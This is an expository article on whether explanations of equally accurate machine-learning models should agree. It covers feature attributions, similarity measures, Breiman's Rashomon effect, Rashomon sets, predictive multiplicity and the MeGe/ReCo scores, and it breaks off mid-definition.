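# Consistency of explanations across models and the Rashomon effect: when agreement between explanations is undesirable

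## Explanations of models and what consistency between them means

An explainer is a method that takes a trained machine-learning model, and usually one input to it, and returns an explanation of the output. Consistency is how similar an explainer's explanations are across different models that are trained on the same task and make similar predictions. Many different models can usually perform about equally well on one task, which researchers call the Rashomon effect, and those models need not use the same features. Lists of what makes a good explanation still often include consistency, which is appealing because a user may well expect the same reasons behind the same decisions.

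### Models and feature attributions

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes a list of features, such as a loan applicant's income and savings, and returns a prediction, such as the probability that the applicant will repay. Training adjusts the parameters to make the loss small, where the loss is a number that measures how far the predictions fall from the true outcomes in the data, such as the average squared error. In a linear regression, the prediction is a weighted sum of the features, and anyone can read the weights directly, but a neural network may have millions of parameters, and reading them one at a time doesn't explain much.

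A small loss does not show how a model reaches its answers. In the introduction to his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar describes a classifier that relied on snow in the background of photographs to tell wolves from dogs, and this reliance did not lower its test scores. Explainers are partly meant to detect this kind of problem.

Most of the explanations discussed here are feature attributions, which give each feature a number for how much it contributed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the attribution for a model f and an input x as φ(f, x), a vector with one entry per feature. This explains a single prediction. Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, notes that explanations of a whole model are usually aggregates of many single-prediction explanations.

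Permutation importance explains a whole model directly, without aggregating explanations of individual predictions. The analyst measures the model's score on a table of data, shuffles one feature's column so that its values land in different rows, and measures the score again. The feature's importance is the drop in score, averaged over several shuffles. *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the documentation of the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, gives the example of a linear model that predicts the progress of diabetes. The model has an R² of 0.356 on held-out patients, meaning that its predictions account for 35.6% of the variation in outcomes. Shuffling a blood measurement labelled s5 lowers R² by 0.204, shuffling body mass index lowers it by 0.176, and shuffling blood pressure lowers it by 0.088.

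The same documentation warns that the number measures how important a feature is to one particular model, and that a different model of the same data could give the same feature a different number. Collinear features, meaning features so strongly correlated that one can largely stand in for another, also cause a problem. If the analyst shuffles one of them, the model still gets most of the information from its partner, so both can look unimportant. In scikit-learn's example with breast cancer data, a naive reader would conclude that no feature mattered.

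Shapley values explain single predictions. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout among the players who earned it together. In Molnar's chapter *Shapley Values*, a model predicts a price of €300,000 for a 50-square-metre apartment on the second floor with a park nearby and a ban on cats, while its average prediction over all apartments is €310,000. The four features are the players, and the payout is the difference of minus €10,000. The calculation starts from the average prediction, reveals the features one at a time, and measures how far each one moves the prediction. Because features can interact, a feature's effect may depend on which ones were revealed before it, so the calculation averages each feature's effect over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this idea into SHAP, now one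 of the standard explainers.

### Consistency as a property of explanations

Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Marko Bohanec included consistency in a list of properties of explanations that they published in 2018, and Molnar restated the list in a textbook chapter, *Properties of Explanations*. Molnar's example compares a linear regression with a support vector machine, a model that fits its boundary or curve using a limited number of critical training examples. Both models are trained on the same task and make very similar predictions. If the same explainer produces very similar explanations for both, the explanations are highly consistent. Molnar calls the property "somewhat tricky" because the two models could be using different features.

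The definition does not specify how similar the predictions must be, which matters because two models with equal accuracy can err on different inputs. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) calls two classifiers prediction-equivalent only if they return the same class for every row of a dataset. In the paper's example, two models both rate a criminal defendant as high-risk, but the main factor differs. For XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, it is prior convictions, with 38% of the attribution. For a logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through a curve to get a probability, it is age, with 42%. Even under this strict definition, the predicted probabilities can differ widely. A model that puts the risk at 51% and one that puts it at 99% return the same class, and it would be odd to demand identical attributions from them.

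### What varies: the model, the input or the explainer

Several other properties sound like consistency, but they differ in what changes between the two things being compared. For consistency, the model changes while the task, input and explainer stay fixed.

Faithfulness is how correctly an explanation describes what its model does. Many authors call it fidelity, though they don't all define it in quite the same way. Molnar defines it as how well the explanation approximates the model's predictions. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, requires the explanation to reflect the model's "true reasoning" correctly and completely. This is more demanding, since an explanation could reproduce every output and still misdescribe the computation behind it. Neither definition depends on whether the model is good. Robnik-Šikonja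 points out that an explanation can be correct when the prediction is wrong. For example, a faithful explanation of the wolf classifier would highlight the snow. Faithfulness is hard to check in practice because analysts rarely have an independent record of how a complex model works.

Stability is how similar one model's explanations are for similar inputs, such as two loan applicants whose incomes differ by a few euros. Molnar considers high stability always desirable, except where the small difference strongly changes the prediction, and attributes low stability to explanation methods that are too sensitive to slight changes in the input or that use random sampling.

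Cross-method disagreement occurs when different explainers give conflicting explanations for the same model and input. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explainers at work. Of the 25, 22 almost always ran more than one explainer on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. The researchers then compared six explainers on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers ranked the features in partly opposite order on multiple defendants. For image classification, agreement depended on whether the explainers scored patches or pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which alter patches of the image, ranked the patches almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.90. Integrated Gradients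 and SmoothGrad, which score each pixel using the slope of the model's output, had a correlation of 0.001. When practitioners were shown conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know.

Such conflicts do not always mean that one explainer is wrong. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method rests on choices users seldom see, such as what it means for a feature to be absent or which baseline the prediction is compared with. Two explainers may therefore measure slightly different things about the same model, so a test of consistency between models has to use the same explainer with the same settings. The test also has to allow for chance, because an explainer that samples at random will give somewhat different attributions for the same model on two runs. Only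 differences larger than that can count as differences between models.

The literature uses "consistency" in different senses. Dembinsky and colleagues use it only for agreement between repeated runs on the same model and input, and deliberately exclude the cross-model sense from their definition. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) applies "explanation consistency" to similar inputs, which is stability. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies the word across network architectures, which is the cross-model sense.

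SHAP adds another meaning of consistency, the easiest to confuse with consistency across models because it also involves two models. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy three conditions, one of which they named consistency. For two models f and f′ and an input x, if adding feature i raises the output of f′ at least as much as it raises the output of f, whatever other features are present, then the attribution must satisfy φᵢ(f′, x) ≥ φᵢ(f, x). When a model changes to depend more on a feature, that feature's attribution may not fall. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) criticizes the Saabas method, an older explainer for decision trees, for violating this condition. The condition does not require models that make the same predictions to have the same attributions. Suppose one lender's model relies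 on income and another's on savings, and both give an applicant the same good score. SHAP can satisfy the condition while attributing the score to income for the first model and to savings for the second. The explanations would then be consistent in Lundberg and Lee's sense but inconsistent in Molnar's.

### Measuring how similar two explanations are

Comparing two explanations requires a measure of similarity. Krishna and colleagues based theirs on what data scientists said in interviews about how they compare explanations: they look at which features rank highest, in what order, and whether each raises or lowers the prediction. Of the 25 people interviewed, 24 thought the raw numbers from different explainers were not comparable. Raw numbers from one explainer on two models are easier to compare, but researchers often use ranks there too. Thackshanaramana does so because practitioners and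 regulators work with statements such as "prior convictions is the top factor".

In a hypothetical example, models A and B both give an applicant a 76% chance of repaying, and each model's average prediction is 60%. Each model's SHAP values for that applicant must therefore add up to 16 percentage points.

| Feature | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +16 | +6 |
| Loan size | −12 | +8 |
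| Savings | +10 | +10 |
| Years in job | +4 | −3 |
| Open accounts | −2 | −5 |

The top three features by absolute value are income, loan size and savings for model A, and savings, loan size and income for model B. The measures from Krishna and colleagues have the following values, with Spearman's rank correlation computed in two ways.

| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement (top-k overlap, k = 3) | Top-three features in common | 3/3 = 1 |
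| Sign agreement (k = 3) | In common, with the same sign | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| Rank agreement (k = 3) | In common, at the same position | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement (k = 3) | In common, same position and same sign | 0/3 = 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order by size | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| Rank correlation, by size | Closeness of the two full rankings | 0.5 |
| Rank correlation, by signed value | The same, from most positive to most negative | 0.2 |

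Spearman's correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. With n features and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. By absolute value, the features in table order rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for model A and 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 for model B. The squared differences sum to 10, so the correlation is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. By signed value, loan size drops to last place for model A and ranks second for model B, the squared differences sum to 16, and the correlation falls to 0.2.

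So the same pair of explanations agrees completely on one measure and not at all on another, and the choice of measure can decide a study's verdict. Thackshanaramana counts disagreement as substantial when the correlation is below 0.5. Models A and B would narrowly avoid that label if features were ranked by size, but would clearly meet it if they were ranked by signed value. Overlap also depends on k, so reported agreement rates mean little without k and the number of features. With k = 1, the overlap between A and B is zero, and with k = 5 it would be 1 for any two models, since there are only five features. Krishna and colleagues used k = 5 for the seven features of COMPAS, where two lists of five must share at least three entries, so feature agreement could not have fallen below 0.6.

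### Explaining the model and explaining the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) distinguish explaining what a model does from using it to learn about the data. Someone refused a loan wants to know what the bank's own model did with the application, not what other models the bank could have trained would have done. A cancer biologist who trains a model to predict drug response from gene activity cares little about the model and wants to learn which genes matter in patients. SHAP can serve either purpose, depending on how it fills in the features it treats as unknown. If it draws their values without regard to the known features, the credit stays on features the model uses. If it draws values that fit the known features, the credit spreads to correlated features. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age,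 income, blood pressure and waist size, without body mass index as an input. Body mass index received no credit with the first method but some with the second, because it is correlated with features the model did use. The second result is wrong as a description of the model but may be useful as a hint about the data.

An explainer that gave the same attribution for models A and B would score perfectly on consistency. Whether the two explanations should agree depends on how the models work and on whether the person asking wants to learn about a model or about the world.

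## The Rashomon effect: different models that predict equally well

Models A and B in the loan example were invented, but real pairs like them are easy to find. The Rashomon effect is named after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give very different accounts of the same violent incident. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman first applied the film's title to models of data.

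### Breiman's argument

At the time, most statisticians assumed a formula for how nature had produced the data, often a weighted sum of the variables plus random noise. They then estimated the weights and treated them as facts about the world. Breiman objected that these conclusions describe the model's mechanism and may be wrong about nature if the model imitates nature badly. The usual checks of fit do little to prevent this error, because many different models pass them when there are more than a few variables.

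Breiman's simplest example is a linear regression. An analyst has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses only five of them. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five. The analyst normally keeps the choice with the smallest error, but many of the others will usually have an error within 1% of it. Breiman writes out three equations with errors this close. One uses variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, another uses 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22, and the last uses 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. Only variable 8 appears twice, with a weight of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in the other. An analyst who stopped at the first equation would report an effect of variable 12, but one who found either of the others would not.

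Breiman names no dataset for these equations, but he also describes his own experiments. A decision tree predicts by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the features. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data and regrew the tree, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three input variables, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Breiman calls this instability. Good models with nearly the same error can have very different forms, so a slight change in the data is enough to switch from one to another.

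Part of his remedy was to average many competing models, which often improves accuracy and makes the result less sensitive to small changes. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, doubts that this is enough, because when several causal models fit the data but contradict each other, their average is rarely the right model.

D'Amour also argues that the problem has grown since 2001. Models became more accurate through neural networks with far more adjustable parameters, which can fit the same data in many more ways. Greater accuracy could otherwise have reduced the problem, since a model that reproduces nature's outputs very closely might have to reproduce its workings too. Recht (2026) notes in *Predictive Models Are Never Clean* that almost anyone would now use these neural networks for the forecasting and recognition problems on Breiman's list.

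### The Rashomon set and the Rashomon ratio

To study the effect, researchers fix a class of models F, such as all decision trees with at most four levels of questions. Let L(f) be the loss of model f on the training data, L\* the smallest loss of any model in the class, and ε a tolerance. The Rashomon set is

{f in F : L(f) ≤ L\* + ε}.

If the loss is the share of wrong predictions, ε = 0.01 admits every model that is at most one percentage point less accurate than the best.

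*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) introduced the Rashomon ratio, the size of the Rashomon set divided by the size of the whole model class. For a finite class, size is the number of models. For models with continuous weights, size is a volume, so the analyst also has to specify which weights are possible.

The model class determines how models in the set can differ. If the class contains only logistic regressions, the models can have different weights, but all of them are weighted sums. A broader class can contain models with entirely different forms. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, trained seven types of model to predict loan defaults from 23 features of people's credit histories. Test accuracy ranged from 69.7% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to 73.8% for an additive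 risk model. A score that adds up separate contributions from 11 features and a single decision tree with seven end points both reached about 72%, although the score contains no interactions between features and the tree works only through interactions.

The set also depends on the tolerance ε. Judged by test accuracy, ε = 0.02 would exclude the random forest and ε = 0.05 would admit all seven models. The accuracies have a margin of about two percentage points, so the smaller value is hard to defend as a line between good and bad models. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) recommends choosing ε large enough that the set probably includes the model that will perform best in actual use, for example from a confidence interval for performance on new data. With ε = 0, an analyst would discard models for differences in training error that may be due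 to chance.

For some simple model classes, a computer can find every member of the set. The TreeFARMS algorithm does this for sparse decision trees, which have few branches, and Rudin and colleagues show a set of 1,365 such trees for the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. Nobody can do the same for a large neural network. It may have millions of continuous weights, and the settings with low loss can lie in many separate regions with no known formula for their boundaries. Researchers therefore train a network many times and keep the runs that come within ε of the best. This gives a biased sample of the set, because it contains only models that one training procedure tends to reach. If the runs differ, they prove that different good models exist, but if they all look alike, there may still be different good models that the procedure never finds.

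### An example with two correlated features

The set is easy to work out for a linear model with two features. Suppose the true relationship is

y = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + noise,

where the noise has variance 1 and is independent of the features. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.95. The model predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2, the loss is the average squared error over an unlimited supply of data, and ε is 0.05.

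Let d1 = w1 − 0.5 and d2 = w2 − 0.5 be the distances of the weights from their true values. The prediction error is then the noise minus d1·x1 + d2·x2. Squaring this and taking the average gives

L(w) = 1 + d1² + d2² + 2(0.95)·d1·d2.

The 1 is the noise variance, which no model can remove, so L\* = 1. The rest is the excess loss, and the Rashomon set contains all weights for which it is at most 0.05. It helps to rewrite it in terms of the sum and the difference of d1 and d2:

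excess loss = 0.975·(d1 + d2)² + 0.025·(d1 − d2)².

Multiplying out the squares confirms that the two forms are equal. The boundary, where this expression equals 0.05, is an ellipse centred on (0.5, 0.5). An error in the sum of the weights adds 39 times as much to the loss as an equally large error in their difference, because the two features nearly always move together and the data provide little information about how to divide the weight between them.

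At the tips of the ellipse the weights sum to exactly 1, so d1 + d2 = 0 and 0.025·(d1 − d2)² = 0.05. Then d1 − d2 = ±√2, so d1 = ±0.707 and d2 = ∓0.707. The weights at the tips are (1.21, −0.21) and (−0.21, 1.21). Along the short axis, where d1 = d2, the ellipse extends only to (0.61, 0.61) and (0.39, 0.39).

| Weights (w1, w2) | Loss | In the Rashomon set? |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.000 | Yes, the best model |
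| (1, 0) | 1.025 | Yes |
| (0, 1) | 1.025 | Yes |
| (1.207, −0.207) | 1.050 | Yes, at a tip |
| (−0.207, 1.207) | 1.050 | Yes, at a tip |
| (0.75, 0.75) | 1.244 | No |

The set therefore contains a model that ignores x2, a model that ignores x1, and models in which one of the features lowers the prediction although both raise y in reality. The weights (0.75, 0.75) fall outside the set, although they are much closer to the true weights than the set's tips are.

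For an input with x1 = x2 = 1, the models at the two tips both predict 1. In a linear model with features centred on 0, a feature's contribution is its weight times its value, so one model gets 1.21 from x1 and −0.21 from x2, and the other gets the reverse. Faithful explanations of the two models must therefore differ. For an input with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, the models predict 1.10 and 0.40. If the features are normally distributed, the predictions are at least this far apart for about one input in nine.

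The best model that gives x1 no weight has w2 = 0.975 and an excess loss of 0.024. If the tolerance ε were below 0.024, every model in the set would give both features a positive weight. Whether "x1 raises the prediction" holds for all good models therefore depends on the tolerance the analyst chose. The Rashomon ratio also depends on the range allowed for the weights. The ellipse has an area of about 0.50, which is 3.1% of the class if each weight may lie between −2 and 2, but 0.5% if the limits are −5 and 5.

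### The Rashomon quartet

Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *Performance is not enough*, built a dataset on which four familiar types of model perform almost identically. They took the idea from Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets from 1973 with the same summary statistics but very different shapes. On separate test data, all four models have an R² of 0.729 and a root mean squared error of 0.354, with differences only in the fourth decimal place.

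The data have three features, each pair with a correlation of 0.9, and 1,000 observations. The outcome is

y = sin((3·x1 + x2)/5) + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of one third. The feature x3 plays no part in the formula, but a model can still use it because it is correlated with the other two. To see what each model does with a feature, Biecek and colleagues set that feature to a series of values, averaged the model's predictions over the values of the other features, and plotted the result, which is called a partial dependence profile.

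| Model | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Strongest, a straight line | Less than a third of the weight of x1 | Small negative weight, not statistically significant |
| Decision tree | The only feature used, flat at both ends | Not used | Not used |
| Random forest | About twice as strong as either other feature | Prediction rises | Prediction rises |
| Neural network | Prediction rises | About as important as x1 | Prediction changes direction |

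These differences follow from how each type of model works. The tree was limited to three levels of questions and picked the most useful feature for each one, so every question was about x1. The random forest considers only a random selection of features at each step, and it often uses x3 in place of x1 when x1 is not in the selection. A linear regression can balance a positive weight on one correlated feature against a negative weight on another.

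No model gets everything right. The linear regression comes close to the true 3-to-1 ratio between x1 and x2 but misses the curve. The tree correctly leaves out x3 but also leaves out x2. Someone who saw only the random forest would wrongly conclude that x3 matters. They could not detect this mistake from the test score, because the error of 0.354 is close to the 0.333 that the noise alone would produce.

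The quartet proves that such a case is possible, but it was not designed to show how common such cases are. Biecek and colleagues adjusted the formula by hand over a few dozen attempts and then tried about a thousand random seeds for the training data until the scores matched. The profiles may also exaggerate the differences between the models. With correlations of 0.9, a high x1 rarely occurs with a low x3, but the profiles average over such combinations, where the training data hardly constrain the models.

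An appendix contains a simpler pair of models that does not depend on correlated features or noise. A single feature x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and y has the same sign as x and the size |x|^0.366 (the exact exponent is (√3 − 1)/2). The best straight line through the origin is y = 1.268·x. The best step function predicts 0.732 for every positive x and −0.732 for every negative x. Both have exactly the same average squared error, about 0.0415. The line's prediction always increases with x, while the step function's prediction depends only on the sign of x.

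### Kinds of multiplicity

There can be many equally good models (solution-space multiplicity), they can give different predictions (predictive multiplicity), and they can reach the same prediction from different evidence (decision-basis multiplicity). Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) use these terms in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* and measure each kind separately. The third, usually called explanation multiplicity, matters most for consistency, because Molnar's definition already assumes that the models make similar predictions.

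Marx and colleagues introduced two measures of predictive multiplicity. Both compare the models in the Rashomon set with a baseline model f₀, normally the one that the developer intends to use. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one model in the set would change:

ambiguity = (1/n) · Σᵢ max over f of 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)].

The bracket counts 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 otherwise. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developer replaced the baseline with one other model from the set:

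discrepancy = max over f of (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)].

Ambiguity counts everyone whose prediction changes under at least one competing model, while discrepancy counts the most predictions that any single competing model changes, so discrepancy is never larger than ambiguity. An example from Marx and colleagues has 100 data points, 25 for each combination of two features that are either 0 or 1. The label is positive if exactly one feature is 1. A linear classifier can only separate positive from negative with a straight line, so it must get at least 25 points wrong, and four linear classifiers get exactly 25 wrong.

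| x1, x2 | True label | Model a | Model b | Model c | Model d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | − | − | − | − | + |
| 0, 1 | + | + | + | − | + |
| 1, 0 | + | + | − | + | + |
| 1, 1 | − | + | − | − | − |

Any two of these models disagree on 50 points, so discrepancy is 50%. On every point, at least one model disagrees with the baseline, so ambiguity is 100%, even though all four models have the same accuracy.

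On real data the figures are lower but still large. For 5,380 defendants in the COMPAS data, the best linear classifier for predicting rearrest had a training error of 32.7%. Among linear classifiers within one percentage point of it, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17%. Marx and colleagues found these values with an exact search. When they instead compared 1,100 logistic regressions trained with different settings, they got only 10% and 7%. Any sample from a Rashomon set can underestimate ambiguity and discrepancy in this way, and for neural networks sampling is the only option.

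Accuracy limits how often two models' predictions can differ. If there are only two possible labels, two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so the share of disagreements cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. When one of the models is the baseline, that sum is at most twice the baseline's error plus ε. With a baseline error of 1% and ε = 0.01, discrepancy is at most 3%. Accuracy sets no such limit on explanations. If a dataset contained the same measurement in two columns, one perfect model could use the first column and another perfect model the second. The two models would make the same predictions on that dataset but share no features.

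Ambiguity and discrepancy, as defined here, do not capture disagreement between models that assign the same label but different probabilities. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends both measures to these cases by counting a conflict whenever the estimated risk changes by at least a chosen amount δ.

Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) give a broader taxonomy in *Systemizing Multiplicity*. Most of the 80 papers they reviewed dealt with predictions or explanations, while about 24% covered other kinds of multiplicity. Equally accurate models can also differ in how fairly they treat groups, who receives a scarce resource, how well they handle unfamiliar data, how complex they are, and which features they combine. Under the paper's general definition, two models exhibit multiplicity if they are within set thresholds of each other on every chosen measure of performance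 but differ by more than a threshold on some other measure. This lets developers include criteria besides the loss. However, because the definition compares models in pairs, it does not always pick out one clear set, whereas a maximum distance from the best model does. For example, model A may be close enough to B, and B to C, while A and C are too far apart.

### Why there are many good models

Correlated features are the most direct cause. In the two-feature example, the tips of the ellipse are √(ε/(1 − ρ)) from the centre, where ρ is the correlation. This distance is 1 for ρ = 0.95 and 0.22 for ρ = 0. Without correlation, each weight would be between 0.28 and 0.72, so every good model would use both features.

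With a small sample, the analyst also cannot tell which models are good. With 20 observations, the standard error of the estimated weights along the ellipse's long axis is about 1, so about one fit in three would fall beyond one of the ellipse's tips. With 2,000 observations, the standard error would be about 0.1. Enough data would therefore determine how the weight is divided between x1 and x2, provided that the true relationship is linear and the features are not exact copies of each other.

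Noise affects the ellipse only through the choice of ε. The noise variance cancelled out of the excess loss, so for a fixed ε the ellipse is the same however noisy the outcomes are. But if an analyst sets ε at 5% of the best loss, an increase in the noise variance from 1 to 4 raises ε from 0.05 to 0.2, which makes the ellipse twice as long and twice as wide.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe another way the Rashomon ratio (the fraction of models in a class that perform well) can rise, in which random errors in the labels lead the analyst to choose a simpler class. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of cases, and then someone flips each label with a probability of 20%. The model's error rises to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%, and the variance of its loss on a single case rises from 0.09 to 0.19. This makes the training loss a less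 reliable guide to performance on new data, and complex models begin to fit the noise. An analyst who tests models on held-out data will notice and move to a simpler class, where the Rashomon ratio is higher.

The last step holds because a more complex class usually contains more good models, but the number of bad models grows even faster. Semenova and colleagues prove this for decision trees under certain assumptions, and on 14 datasets they found that the ratio fell as they allowed deeper trees. When they added noise to the labels of 12 datasets and kept the class fixed, the number of trees in the Rashomon set rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger sets rests mostly on experiments rather than on tight mathematical bounds. The set can also be large when there is little noise. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a standard collection of handwritten digits,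 whose classes are so far apart that almost any method does well. The set can be tiny when a complicated rule determines every label without error.

A large set is more likely to contain a simple model. Rudin and colleagues conclude that for noisy data in tables, such as records of loans, patients or defendants, analysts often don't need to trade accuracy for a model that people can read. Breiman had drawn nearly the opposite lesson, that accuracy generally requires complex models. His own results suggest that this depends on the data. A random forest misclassified 3.4% of letters and a single tree 12.4%, but their error rates for predicting diabetes were 24.2% and 25.3%. A readable model needs no separate explainer, since anyone can see what it does. However, it does not show which features matter in the world, because a set of 1,365 readable trees leaves that question open just as a set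 of neural networks does. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) accepts Breiman's argument that analysts cannot determine which of many equally good models generated the data.

Some tasks leave the choice between models open because the test only measures performance on data like the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data of this kind. They compare it to a system with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions and no reason to prefer one. Identically trained models then go wrong in different ways, whereas a flaw in the data can mislead every model in the same way. For example, if doctors draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions,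 any model that makes the best use of the photographs will learn to look for ink.

To test for this, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same systems several times, often changing only the random seed, which fixes the random numbers used in training. The models had nearly the same test scores. The researchers then gave them harder tests, such as pixelated photographs, medical images from a different type of camera, and sentences that differed only in the gender of a pronoun. The models' scores varied far more on these tests, sometimes ten times as much, according to D'Amour's later summary. These differences are in the models' outputs, so no explainer could have produced them. The models had learned to use different information, which the ordinary test could not detect.

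Random choices in training determine which of a task's possible solutions the developer gets, though they do not by themselves cause the task to have many solutions. Ganesh and colleagues class these choices as arbitrary, as opposed to intentional choices, which a developer makes for their known effect, and conventional ones, which a developer copies from common practice. This distinction matters in practice because a developer can justify an intentional choice to someone affected by the model, but can hardly justify the choice of a seed.

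Apicella and colleagues separated three sources of randomness: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They varied one source at a time and trained pools of 100 networks for each, on tabular and image data. Varying the starting weights often spread the accuracies more widely, so fewer networks came within the tolerance, but those that did often disagreed more in their predictions. Varying the order of examples or the dropout generally gave larger sets of more similar networks. Adding models to a given set can never lower its ambiguity, but when two different sets are compared, the one with more good models may well be less diverse.

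## Why explanations of models trained on one task should have something in common

However much equally good models differ, they all come from the same data. That is a reason to expect their explanations to overlap. The argument has two premises:

1. Models trained on the same data that predict alike have learned the same regularities.
2. A faithful explainer reports the regularities that a model has learned.

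If both premises hold, faithful explanations of such models must share some components. The explanations need not be identical, since each model may also have learned things the others have not.

### Testing the premises

The first premise fails too often to serve as a general rule. In Thackshanaramana's everyday version, two models that make the same decision about every patient, defendant or applicant presumably rely on the same evidence. But in tests on 24 datasets from 16 fields, attributions gave importance to different features in more than a third of the cases where two models made identical predictions.

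A weaker version still holds, as a small extension of the earlier linear example shows. The extension adds a third feature, x3, that is uncorrelated with the other two, and the true relationship becomes y = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5·x3 + noise. The correlation between x1 and x2 is still 0.95, and the tolerance ε is still 0.05. Model weights in the Rashomon set then have the following ranges.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
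|---|---|---|
| Weight of x1 | −0.22 | 1.22 |
| Weight of x2 | −0.22 | 1.22 |
| Weights of x1 and x2 added together | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| Weight of x3 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

A model that ignores x3 has an excess loss of at least 0.25, five times the tolerance, because no other feature carries the same information. A model that ignores x1 has an excess loss of only 0.024. All good models therefore use x3 and give the correlated pair, x1 and x2, a total weight of about 1, but they differ in how they divide that weight. An explainer that treated x1 and x2 as one group would still describe each model correctly, and its explanations would be similar across these models whenever the two features have similar values.

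The amount of data also matters. In *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), researchers trained ten models on the same dataset and counted how often each pair made the same prediction on test data. Models trained only on labels often disagreed when the dataset was small and agreed more as it grew. Models that also received reasons for the correct labels agreed at every size. The researchers infer that models that agree closely probably use the same reasons. But they measured only whether predictions agreed, so the experiment supports the first premise indirectly at best.

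The second premise also needs a qualification, because a faithful explanation of one prediction covers only what the model did with that input. A decision tree that has learned rules about ten features may apply three of them to a given applicant. Two trees could learn much the same rules and still apply different ones to the same applicant, so the argument works better for explanations that aggregate many inputs.

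The explanations must also use the same terms so that we can tell whether they share a component. Attributions for tabular data do, because every model has the same columns, but explanations in terms of concepts inside a network may not. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes giving every training run the same library of concepts, the same definition of a concept's absence and the same additive way of dividing up the output. This makes explanations from different runs comparable but does not ensure they agree.

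So the existence of many good models weakens the first premise but barely affects the second. If two models have learned different things, a faithful explainer will show the difference.

### MeGe and ReCo

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, turned the idea into two scores for image classifiers. They started from algorithmic stability, a property of training procedures. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability Recent Advancements in Explaining Large Vision Models*, gives the formal definition: a procedure is stable to degree ξ if training on two datasets that differ in at most one example never changes the loss on any input by more than ξ. Such a procedure does not depend much on any single example, which limits overfitting. (This is a different property from the stability of explanations.)

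Fel and colleagues apply the same idea to explanations. If the dark fur around the eyes is good general evidence for a panda, a model should use it in a given photograph whether or not that photograph was in its training data. They test this as follows:

1. Split the dataset into k folds of equal size, and train each model fᵢ on everything except fold Vᵢ. They used k = 5.
2. For each image x in Vᵢ, explain the output of fᵢ, which did not train on x, and the output of every other model fⱼ, which did.
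3. Measure the distance δ between the two explanations.
4. Put δ into a set S⁼ if both models classify x correctly, or into a set S≠ if only one does. Discard it if both are wrong.

They never compare two models that both trained on x, because two models that had memorized the image might have the same explanation for that reason alone. The distance between two heatmaps, which give each pixel a score, is 1 − |ρ|, where ρ is their Spearman's rank correlation. Because of the absolute value, two heatmaps that rank the pixels in exactly opposite order have a distance of 0, as if they were identical.

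The first score, mean generalizability or MeGe, depends only on the cases where both models are right:

MeGe = 1 / (1 + average of the distances in S⁼).

It equals 1 if the explanations always match, and it falls as they move apart.

The second score is relative consistency, or ReCo. For a threshold γ, let A(γ) be the share of S⁼ among all distances up to γ, and B(γ) the share of S≠ among all distances above γ. Then

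ReCo = max over γ of A(γ) + B(γ) − 1.

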